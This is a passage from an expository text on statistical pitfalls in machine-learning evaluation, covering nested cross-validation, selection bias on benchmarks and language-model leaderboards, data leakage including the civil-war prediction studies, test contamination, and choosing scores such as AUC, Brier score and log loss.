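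Picking the top scorer is still sensible. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as the standard deviation of the scores due to chance. On average, the best score is then about 81.5% and the winner's true accuracy is about 75.7%, so the winner is better than the average model, but by only half as much as the scores indicate.

### Nested cross-validation

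Tuning a hyperparameter by cross-validation has the same problem. If an analyst tries 20 ridge penalties and keeps the one with the lowest cross-validation error, that error is the minimum of 20 noisy estimates, so it usually underestimates the test error.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this on at least 1,000 simulated data sets. Each had 20 cases in each of two classes and 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the class, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They tuned two methods. Shrunken centroids assigns a case to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling the class averages towards the overall average. A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.

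The lowest cross-validation error was under 30% in 18.5% of the data sets for shrunken centroids and in 38% for the support vector machine. Random guessing on 40 new cases would produce an error that low about 0.3% of the time. On 20,000 new cases, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon selected the genes afresh each time they left out a case, so the overly low error estimates did not come from using the test cases to choose genes.

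The solution is to treat tuning as part of fitting and to cross-validate the whole procedure:

1. Split the data into outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. On the remaining data, run an ordinary cross-validation, the inner loop, for every candidate value of the hyperparameter.
3. Choose the value with the lowest inner error, and fit the model with that value to all the data outside the outer fold.
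4. Predict the outcomes in the outer fold and record the losses.
5. Do the same for every other outer fold and average the losses. This average is the estimate of test error.
6. For actual use, run the inner loop once on all the data, choose the hyperparameter, and fit the final model.

The cases used to assess a model in step 4 did not influence its parameters or its hyperparameter. Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the error on new cases, both for these data and for data in which ten genes did differ between the classes.

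Tuning may select different hyperparameters in different outer folds. This is acceptable because the estimate describes the whole procedure of tuning and then fitting. But if an analyst runs nested cross-validation on ten methods and reports the lowest error, that estimate is again biased downward, because it was also used to choose the method. To avoid this, the analyst would need to include the choice of method in the inner loop.

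The main drawback of nested cross-validation is computing time. By the formula that Baygin and colleagues give, five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate values require 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits. The extra computing isn't always worthwhile. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which is about predicting a chemical's activity from its structure, points out that the bias from selection may be negligible if the analyst compares only a few stable models. It also describes how ordinary cross-validation can seem accurate because two biases cancel. Holding out more data makes each model worse, which raises the estimated error, and at some point this offsets the optimism from selection. In the paper's example that happened somewhere between 40% and 80% held out, but the point depends on the data and on how many models the analyst tried, so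 nobody can aim for it.

### Overfitting the selection criterion

Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of the tuned model's error, but tuning can still choose poor settings. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. If a criterion is too low by the same amount for every candidate, the best candidate still ranks first, but noise in an unbiased criterion can put a worse one ahead.

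Cawley and Talbot tested this with kernel ridge regression, a penalised method whose predictions depend on how similar a new case is to each training case. They compared a version in which a single hyperparameter controls how fast similarity falls with distance and a version with a separate hyperparameter for each input. The second includes the first as a special case, so with ideal settings it could never do worse.

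Both versions of the model had their settings chosen by minimising the leave-one-out error. On eight of thirteen benchmark data sets, the flexible version had a lower leave-one-out error than the simple one but a higher error rate on test data. On the heart disease data, the flexible version's leave-one-out sum of squares was 37.0, compared with 42.6 for the simple version, but its test error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7%. It had a significantly lower test error on only one data set. Because the flexible version had more hyperparameters to adjust, its settings could be fitted more closely to peculiarities of the sample.

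Cawley and Talbot suggest using fewer hyperparameters, penalising extreme values, or averaging over several settings instead of choosing one. They also warn that evaluating methods without repeating the tuning on each training set favours those that overfit most in selection. This bias can rank the wrong method first, even when a study applies the same flawed procedure to every method.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

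Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 held-out cases. Both are right on 740 of them and both are wrong on 160. Model A alone is right on 60 and model B alone on 40, which makes A 80% accurate and B 78%. The models do equally well on 900 cases, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from the other 100. Its standard error is about √100/1,000, or 1 point, so A's lead is two standard errors. If we treated the two accuracies as independent, the standard error would be 1.8 points and A's lead would look like noise. McNemar's test is the standard form of the paired calculation. For other losses, the analyst subtracts one model's loss from the other's on every case and divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error.

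Comparing two fitted models doesn't by itself show that one method is better than another, because the result might change with different training data. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 random splits of one benchmark. The first did better on 64 splits and the second on 36, and the average difference was not significant. A researcher who used only one split could therefore have concluded that either classifier was better.

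Many researchers deal with this by running a t-test on the differences from ten folds, or from many random splits, as if each were a separate experiment. Because the training sets overlap, the test gives too many false positives. In 1998, Thomas Dietterich showed this by simulating methods that were equally good. The t-test gave false positives far too often on random splits and somewhat too often on ten folds. The rate was acceptable for McNemar's test on a single hold-out set and for a test Dietterich built from five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation.

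Random splits are the worst case because the researcher can always add more of them, and without a correction, enough splits of the same data would make almost any difference significant. With 100 splits that each hold out 10% of the data, Nadeau and Bengio's correction for overlapping training sets, described in the previous section, multiplies the variance of the results by 0.121 instead of 0.010, which reduces a t statistic of 3.0 to 0.9.

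In large samples, the usual intervals are valid for the average test error of the K models fitted in a run, provided that no single training observation affects the losses much. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that two methods can each meet this condition while their comparison does not.

Their example is a pair of lassos with slightly different penalties. The quantity that has to shrink towards zero is

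r = n × γ / σ²,

where n is the size of each training set, γ measures how much the loss changes when one training observation is replaced by another, and σ² is the variance of the expected loss across test cases. For a single lasso, σ² settles at a constant while γ falls fast enough for r to vanish. For the difference between two lassos, σ² also falls, in proportion to 1/n², because the two models become more and more alike. But γ falls no faster than 1/n^2.5, so r grows at least as fast as √n.

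The problem comes from inputs whose true coefficients are zero. One observation can determine whether a lasso keeps such an input, and it may change the result for one lasso but not the other. In simulations with ten inputs, six of them useless, and samples of up to 100,000, the intervals for the difference were much too narrow, although those for a single lasso were accurate. Ridge regression, which doesn't set coefficients to zero, didn't have this problem.

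Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative, which is to combine separate intervals for the two models' errors. If the 97.5% intervals are 0.19 to 0.23 and 0.20 to 0.24, the difference lies between 0.19 − 0.24 = −0.05 and 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03 with at least 95% confidence. This interval can be far too wide because it doesn't account for how the two errors tend to rise and fall together. Bayle and colleagues don't claim that other methods fail in the same way. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical lassos does little harm. The practical danger is that a paper will report a trivial difference as an established improvement.

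### One public test set and many users

An analyst can keep a private hold-out set for a single use, but researchers who share a benchmark test on the same cases for years and see each score before designing the next model. This can inflate scores more than picking the best of a fixed list of models. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses for a test set of 200 yes-or-no cases. The best set will score about 59%. If they instead reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote on each case, the vote will score about 71%, though it would still be right only half the time on new cases.

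In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable hold-out to prevent this. Analysts never see the hold-out data. They submit models to a program that compares each model's error on the training data with its error on the hold-out set. If the two are close, the program returns the training error, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hold-out error with random noise added. The proof that this works uses differential privacy, a theory for protecting personal records. If no single case can noticeably change the program's answers, analysts can't adapt their models to the peculiarities of those cases. The hold-out set eventually stops being reliable, after the program has reported many large discrepancies.

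Most benchmarks have no such protection, yet two studies from 2019 found little of the serious overfitting that researchers expected. Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The best models' lead grew slightly on the new test sets, whereas it should have shrunk if they had got ahead by overfitting the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 contests on Kaggle, where contestants see their scores on one part of the test data and the final ranking depends on another part. The two sets of scores mostly agreed.

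These results are less surprising given how little selection can inflate scores on a large test set. The ImageNet test used 50,000 images, so the standard error for a model with 75% accuracy is 0.2 points, and the best score among 1,000 equally accurate, independent models would be only about 0.6 points too high. The models in the study differed by more than 20 points in accuracy. The results are good evidence about large test sets and large differences in the 2010s, but many rankings of language models now depend on much smaller differences.

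### Leaderboards for language models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

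To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but the paper reports its result as a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another.

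Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, so its results had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. It estimated that testing 50 versions would raise the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. It added that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

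Arena is right about the simulation, and right that some of the gain from testing many versions is real. The overlapping intervals are a weaker defence. The overlap means the gap between the copies could be chance, and a company exploits chance gaps when it publishes only the higher score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best score among 27 identical models would be about 21 points too high on average. The bias shrinks with more votes, as Arena says, but only gradually. If a score averages old and new votes equally, an 11-point bias after 3,000 votes is still 6.6 points after another 2,000. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response on social media had skipped the main complaint, that companies could pick the best of dozens of scores and hide the rest.

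Picking the highest score from many models tends to overstate the winner's ability, even when every result is reported. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, when it listed 173 models, two of which shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leading score was 0.9 points too high. That is only half the standard error of a single model's score, because the models differ in ability and share many errors. But seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. There was also too little data to rank the 13 models in the top group against each other. Across 14 benchmarks,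 the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Xu and colleagues can correct only for models that appear on the leaderboard. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand. That number depends on how strongly the versions' scores correlate. Under a range of plausible correlations, choosing the best of 27 versions requires as large a correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones.

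An outsider can't easily find the right correlation. In one family of models, the answers to individual questions correlated at 0.90 but the overall scores at only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general test with 14,042, and nearly all its sampling noise came from the smaller test. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the general test instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

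Hidden versions hardly matter for many published rankings. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be evidence of a real difference, even if nobody had tested any hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. These results don't contradict the ImageNet study, because a benchmark can reliably separate strong models from weak ones but not models with adjacent ranks.

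### The same problem in psychology

Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, compare these practices with the ones behind psychology's failed replications. Psychologists have an incentive to find statistical significance, and machine-learning researchers to beat the best published score. Both can achieve this by trying many analyses and reporting one. The machine-learning counterpart of p-hacking is filtering the data or choosing the accuracy measure after seeing the results. According to Hullman and colleagues, machine-learning papers often omit how many models the researchers trained before the one they highlight.

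Selection exaggerates results in both fields. If a true psychological effect equals the standard error of its estimates, and journals publish only estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the published estimates will average 2.5 times the true effect. A journal's threshold and a leaderboard's top place select results differently, but both favour estimates inflated by chance, and both exaggerate more when samples are small.

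Machine-learning researchers can also get a favourable result by putting less effort into the competing method. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which better tuning of older methods removed most or all of the advantage claimed for newer ones. Efron raised this objection to Breiman in 2001.

Claims are easier to prove wrong in psychology than in machine learning. A psychologist can repeat an experiment on new people, although researchers may argue about whether the replication was close enough. A claim that a model scored 79% on a benchmark is only about that benchmark, and new data can't refute it, because few benchmarks define their population well enough for anyone to draw another sample.

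The proposed reforms are similar too. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask providers how many candidates they tried and whether they fixed the list before seeing any results, much as psychologists fix their analysis when they preregister a study. Hullman and colleagues warn that openness can't make up for noise that is large compared with the effect being studied. Likewise, full disclosure would let readers correct a leaderboard lead for selection, but a lead of 0.17 standard errors would still be uninformative without more test cases.

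## Keeping test information out of training

A larger test set makes a score more precise, but the score can still be far too high if information about the test cases has reached the model. Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Tuning on the test data is one cause. Most other causes arise earlier, when analysts clean the data, choose inputs or split the cases.

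### Three kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship won't exist in the population the researchers make claims about, so the model's test score is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan sort the causes into three groups.

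Test information can leak into training when researchers don't cleanly separate the training and test data. In the simplest case, a study has no test set at all. More often, researchers split the data only after a step that used all of it. For instance, when one outcome is rare, they may add copies of the rare cases, or artificial cases that resemble them. If they do this before splitting, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. Duplicate records in the original data have the same effect.

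Another is an input that would not be available in use, or that reveals the answer. One study's model predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for that condition. A doctor who already knows that a patient takes these drugs has little need for the prediction. No statistical test can identify such inputs, because whether an input is fair depends on when and why somebody will use the model. In the diabetes records, the number of hospital visits in the year before admission is a fair input, but a count for the whole calendar year would not be, because it could include the readmission itself.

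The last is a test set unlike the population of interest. Researchers may test a forecast on data older than the training data, put the same patients on both sides of the split, or select the test cases in a biased way. One study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the test was easier than diagnosis in a clinic.

Kapoor and Narayanan count biased sampling as leakage, though they acknowledge that earlier writers did not. This stretches the term, since leaving out borderline cases gives the model no information about the remaining ones. It also requires a different fix. Correcting the autism study would have meant restoring the borderline cases, because a cleaner split between training and test data would not have helped.

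### Choosing inputs from pure noise

A textbook by Trevor Hastie and two co-authors describes a simulation of 50 cases, 25 in each of two classes. Each case has 5,000 inputs drawn from a normal distribution and unrelated to the class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. An analyst picks the 100 inputs that correlate most strongly with the class across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each case the class of its nearest neighbour on those inputs. Over 50 repetitions, the cross-validation error averaged 3%.

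A rough calculation explains the low error. With 50 cases, the correlation between an unrelated input and the class has a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. The highest 100 of 5,000 such correlations average about 0.34 by chance, so the two class averages differ by about 0.68 standard deviations on each selected input. Each input separates the classes only weakly, but the classifier uses all 100 together. The squared distance between two cases, summed over the 100 inputs, averages about 180 within a class and 219 between classes, so a case's nearest neighbour usually belongs to its own class.

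Cross-validation doesn't expose the problem, because the held-out cases helped to choose the inputs. In a random fold of ten cases, the selected inputs still had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the class, when it should have been zero. The repair is to choose the inputs again inside each fold:

1. Split the cases into folds and set one fold aside.
2. Using only the other folds, calculate the correlations, pick the 100 best inputs and fit the classifier.
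3. Predict the classes in the fold set aside.
4. Do the same for every other fold, choosing the inputs afresh each time, and average the errors.
5. For actual use, choose the inputs and fit the classifier on all the data.

On average, the selected inputs then have no correlation with the class in the held-out fold, and the expected error is 50%. Different folds will select different inputs, which is acceptable here, as it is in nested cross-validation. Any other step that learns from the data, including filling in missing values and merging rare categories, also belongs inside the folds.

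The same thing happens with real data. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a 2002 study by Ambroise and McLachlan that used data with fewer than 100 samples and between 2,000 and 7,000 inputs. When the researchers chose the inputs before cross-validating, leave-one-out error rates were very close to zero. Error rates on samples held out from the start were 15 to 20 percentage points higher. In one case the leave-one-out error was zero even after the researchers scrambled the class labels.

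### Which steps do the most harm

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effects by running pairs of analyses, one clean and one with a single deliberate leak, on 2,047 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. The median data set had 1,901 cases and 18 inputs. Rescaling the inputs, removing outliers or compressing the variables using all the data changed the average AUC by 0.001 or less. Choosing inputs using all the data was also harmless at typical sizes, but it raised the AUC by an average of 0.018 in 49 data sets with more than one input for every ten cases. Those data sets still had far fewer inputs per case than the noise example, which has 100.

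Data preparation that uses the outcome is riskier. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome of the cases in it. Target encoding on all the data raised the AUC by 0.021, whereas replacing categories with arbitrary numbers raised it by only 0.0006.

Leaks can also change which model looks best. Roth copied test cases into the training data and found that flexible models gained most, since they can reproduce individual cases. At 30% duplication, the highest level tested, the AUC rose by 0.064 more for an unrestricted decision tree than for logistic regression.

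Hastie's textbook includes one exception to the rule about folds. Analysts may screen inputs before splitting the data if they ignore the outcome, for instance by keeping the 1,000 inputs that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this. Roth's results suggest that the bias is tiny for ordinary tables of data, but they provide little evidence about data sets with 50 cases and thousands of inputs. Moving the step inside the folds usually takes only some extra computing time, so analysts rarely have a reason to rely on the exception.

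### Folds that match the use

Repeating every step inside the folds does not prevent leakage if related observations are split between folds. Suppose that 100 patients have two scans each, that half of the patients have a disease, and that the scans contain no sign of it. Suppose also that two scans of one person always look more alike than scans of different people. If the scans are divided at random into ten folds of 20, the chance that a patient's other scan is in the training data is 180/199, or about 90%. In those cases a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the diagnosis from the other scan, and in the rest it is right about half the time. Its cross-validated accuracy is therefore about 95%, but its accuracy on new patients would be 50%.

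The solution is to keep each patient's records in one fold. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of tissue, but its training and test data included images from the same patients. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) makes the same objection to a study of gesture recognition for rescue drones. Baygin and colleagues add that leaving out one record at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the person's other records stay in the training data. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds doesn't help either, because it only gives a steadier estimate of accuracy on people whose records were also used for training.

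Kapoor and Narayanan allow dependence between training and test data when the claim is about a population with the same dependence. For example, if a phone only has to recognise the gestures of an owner who has already recorded some, the test should use new gestures from people in the training data.

Forecasting models should be tested on data from a later period than their training data. An analyst might fit a model to the years 2015 to 2019 and test it on 2020, then fit it to 2015 to 2020 and test it on 2021, and so on. If the model predicts readmission within 30 days, the analyst should also exclude patients discharged in the 30 days before each test period from the training data, because a hospital making predictions on 1 January would not yet know which of December's patients would return.

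Maps have a similar problem because neighbouring places tend to have similar soil, weather and wildlife. If an analyst holds out random locations, most will have training locations close by. Block cross-validation divides the map into areas and holds out one at a time. This suits a model that will predict for unsurveyed regions, but it is too hard a test for a model that only fills small gaps between existing measurements.

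Roth compared random folds with time-ordered splits on 129 data sets. In the 14 with verified timestamps, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average. The difference was near zero in the 92 sets of currency data that served as a control and in the 23 sets whose time column had no real meaning. Fourteen data sets are too few for a reliable average, but the pattern makes sense, since the order of the cases matters only if something changes over time.

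### Predicting civil wars

Political scientists had for years used logistic regression, with inputs such as national income, to explain why civil wars begin. In 2016 Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* that a random forest predicted the start of wars much better than logistic regression. Colaresi and Mahmood in 2017 and Wang in 2019 also reported large advantages for complex models.

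Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 recent papers that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their code and data. Four of the papers claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four and no such errors in the other eight. An earlier version of their paper, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives the AUCs before and after they removed the leakage. For each study, the table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression.

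| Study | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The problem began with missing values in the 2016 study's test data, which had 896 rows and 19 wars starting. More than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values at all. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together and used the outcome as one of its variables. The program therefore filled in different values for rows with and without a war. For one important input, the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy, the real values overlapped heavily between war and peace, but the filled-in values did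 not overlap at all.

This helped the random forest more than the regressions. A forest can learn that a narrow range of values indicates peace, whereas in an ordinary logistic regression the predicted risk of war can only rise or only fall as an input increases. Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the leak with a single simulated input that averaged one standard deviation higher in war than in peace. With complete data, no rule could be right more than about 69% of the time. But when they deleted values and filled them in by the same method, the forest's test accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

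The mistake was hard to find, and two published critiques of the 2016 paper missed it. One of them, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* (Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, 2019), objected that the paper used a single cross-validation both to tune the model and to estimate its error. Muchlinski and colleagues replied with revised code, but it still filled in missing values in the two data sets together. Colaresi and Mahmood had meanwhile reused the filled-in training data in their own work, as had Wang.

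The fourth paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, used inputs that revealed the outcome. One was the duration of the war, which the data set records only if a war started. With these inputs, boosted trees were 99.0% accurate and logistic regression 98.7%. Without them, accuracy fell to 97.4% and 97.2%, slightly below the 97.5% from predicting that each country would stay at war or at peace as in the previous year.

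The choice of folds also matters in Wang's study. The corrected AUCs in the table come from shuffled folds, which mix past and future data. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the best complex model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression's fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, putting logistic regression ahead. Some of the drop may come from having less training data.

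These results remove the evidence that complex models have a large advantage over logistic regression. The regressions performed about as well, even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars and had not tuned them to predict new ones. But the results don't establish that logistic regression is better. With 19 wars in the test data, an AUC of about 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so 0.64 and 0.68 are indistinguishable. Kapoor and Narayanan also say they do not endorse testing on data with 95% of the values missing, even when researchers fill them in properly.

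### How many papers have leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. They counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields in their 2022 version, and revised this to 294 papers, still in 17 fields, in the published version of 2023. Their running online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, a figure Roth still cited two years later. In AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this is a vast underestimate, because in many fields researchers who look systematically for leakage find it in most of the studies they sample.

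They are probably right about that, but the total mixes errors of different kinds. One review of legal research contributes 156 of the 648 papers. Another 79 come from reviews that reported only a lack of separate test data, a mistake much older than machine learning. The total also doesn't show how common these errors are across science, because nobody has drawn a random sample of papers. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers in law but in only 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging.

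### Test questions in language models' training data

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which includes many published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this kind of duplication "contamination". Outsiders can rarely search for the duplicates because most companies don't release their training data, so they usually have to infer contamination from how the models behave.

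In 2025 Shanchao Liang and two colleagues tried this with SWE-bench Verified, the software tasks discussed in the previous section. They gave models the description of a bug without any of the code and asked which file contained it. Accuracy was as high as 76% on the benchmark, but at most 53% on software projects outside it. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since a model can know a popular project well without having memorised the test. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Those reproductions are stronger evidence of contamination than the accuracy gap, but they don't show how many points a model gained.

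Researchers can estimate the gain by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing how far the scores fall, but it is difficult to make the new questions equally hard. Recht and colleagues, for example, attributed the lower scores on the new ImageNet test set to harder images, while Roth attributes them to years of reusing the old test set. Questions written after a model's training ended avoid contamination for that model, but they can enter the training data of the next one.

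### Looking for leakage

Published results sometimes contain warning signs of leakage. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, almost no confusion between classes, and training and test curves that move closely together. An easy problem can also produce all of these, so they are only reasons to look further. Their absence is weak evidence that there is no leak. For example, one civil-war model had an AUC of 0.75 after correction, and a small leak would have left its score looking unremarkable. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the errors in the four civil-war papers just by reading them.

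A reader with the code and data can scramble the outcomes and rerun the whole analysis from the raw data. The score should fall to the level of guessing. In the noise example it would not, because the analyst would find another 100 inputs that happened to match the scrambled classes. For repeated measurements, the reader should shuffle the diagnoses between patients and keep each patient's records together. The classifier with two scans per patient would then still score about 95%. Scrambling doesn't detect an input that gives away the outcome, such as the duration of a war, because it also breaks the link between that input and the outcome. To find such inputs, the reader has to go through them all one by one and ask when each value became known.

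Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with every scientific claim based on a predictive model. To answer its 21 questions, researchers have to argue that the test data never interacted with the training data, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population of interest. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. This is an easy test, because they already knew what the errors were. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning may miss subtle leaks.

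REFORMS is a broader checklist that Kapoor and Narayanan developed with a group of 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences. Its 32 items cover eight kinds of common pitfalls, including leakage. AI Snake Oil presents it as a way for researchers to catch their own mistakes, but warns that checklists won't help unless researchers also take more care in their work and have more incentive to try reproducing published results.

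## Choosing a score and a baseline

Even with clean test data, an analyst has to decide what to measure. A useless model can score very high on the most obvious measure, accuracy, which is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly.

### Accuracy and base rates

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. This share is the base rate, or prevalence. A model that predicts "no" for everybody is 99% accurate and never finds a case. Compare it with a test that has 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people with the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people without it). Among 10,000 people, the results would be:

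| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Negative test | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

The test is 90% accurate, so by this measure it is worse than always predicting "no", which is 99% accurate. Its positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, is 90/1,080, or 8.3%. Most positive results are false alarms because there are 99 healthy people for every ill one. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, the same test would have a positive predictive value of 90%.

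Whether the test is worth using depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. Suppose instead that a missed case is L times as bad as a false alarm. Measured in false alarms, the total harm is 100L from always predicting "no", 10L + 990 from using the test, and 9,900 from treating everybody as ill. The test does the least harm when L is between 11 and 891. More generally, it is worth acting on a predicted risk above 1/(1 + L). In the umbrella example, L is 4 (a loss of 8 units against 2), so the threshold is 20%, as before.

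### Discrimination and calibration

Using such a threshold requires a predicted risk for each person. AUC measures discrimination, which is how well the predicted risks separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. Calibration is how well the risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will return to hospital.

Suppose 10 of a hospital's 100 low-risk patients return, and 30 of its 100 high-risk patients do. Model A predicts these rates correctly, while model B predicts double these rates. A third model predicts the overall rate of 20% for every patient.

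| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 0.66 | 0.200 | 0.578 |
| Overall rate | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.500 |

A and B have the same AUC because they put the patients in the same order. If the hospital has 100 places to fill in a follow-up programme, it will choose the same patients with either model, so calibration doesn't matter. Even then, AUC is only a rough guide, because it depends on the whole ranking, but the hospital only needs to know who is in the top 100.

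Calibration matters when the hospital compares each risk with a threshold, or when a doctor tells a patient the number. Suppose a return costs $1,000 and a $150 home visit always prevents it, so a visit is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is above 15%. With model A, the hospital visits only the high-risk group and saves 30 × $1,000 − 100 × $150 = $15,000. With model B, it visits everybody and saves $10,000, the same as if it had used the overall rate.

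Poor calibration is usually easier to correct than poor discrimination. Given enough new outcomes, an analyst could notice that model B's risks are twice as high as they should be and halve them. Halving them wouldn't change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. A model can also lose its calibration when a hospital uses it on a new population. Good calibration isn't enough either, since giving every patient the overall rate is perfectly calibrated here but doesn't help anyone choose between patients.

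### Proper scores

The Brier score and log loss depend on both properties. In the example, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed rates, plus the average of r(1 − r), where r is the observed rate in each group. For model B the two parts are 0.05 and 0.15, so its score is 0.20. Model A has no gap, so its score is the second part alone, 0.15.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected squared error is

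p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. The expected log loss is also lowest there. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), so for any risk below 50% the best report is zero. A hospital that chose models by absolute error would favour ones that told nearly every patient they were safe.

The two proper scores differ most for rare outcomes. Predicting 0.1% when the true risk is 1% raises the expected log loss by 25% but the expected Brier score by less than 1%. Log loss is therefore the better choice if the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% risk would change a decision. If a hospital knows its costs, as in the home-visit example, it can calculate the savings on held-out patients directly.

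### One phenomenon, many scores

The same predictions can look much better on one score than on another. Nakatani and Hashimoto's AUC of 0.62 for the diabetes patients is about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect ranking, but their Brier score was only 2% or 3% better than the score from giving every patient the same risk.

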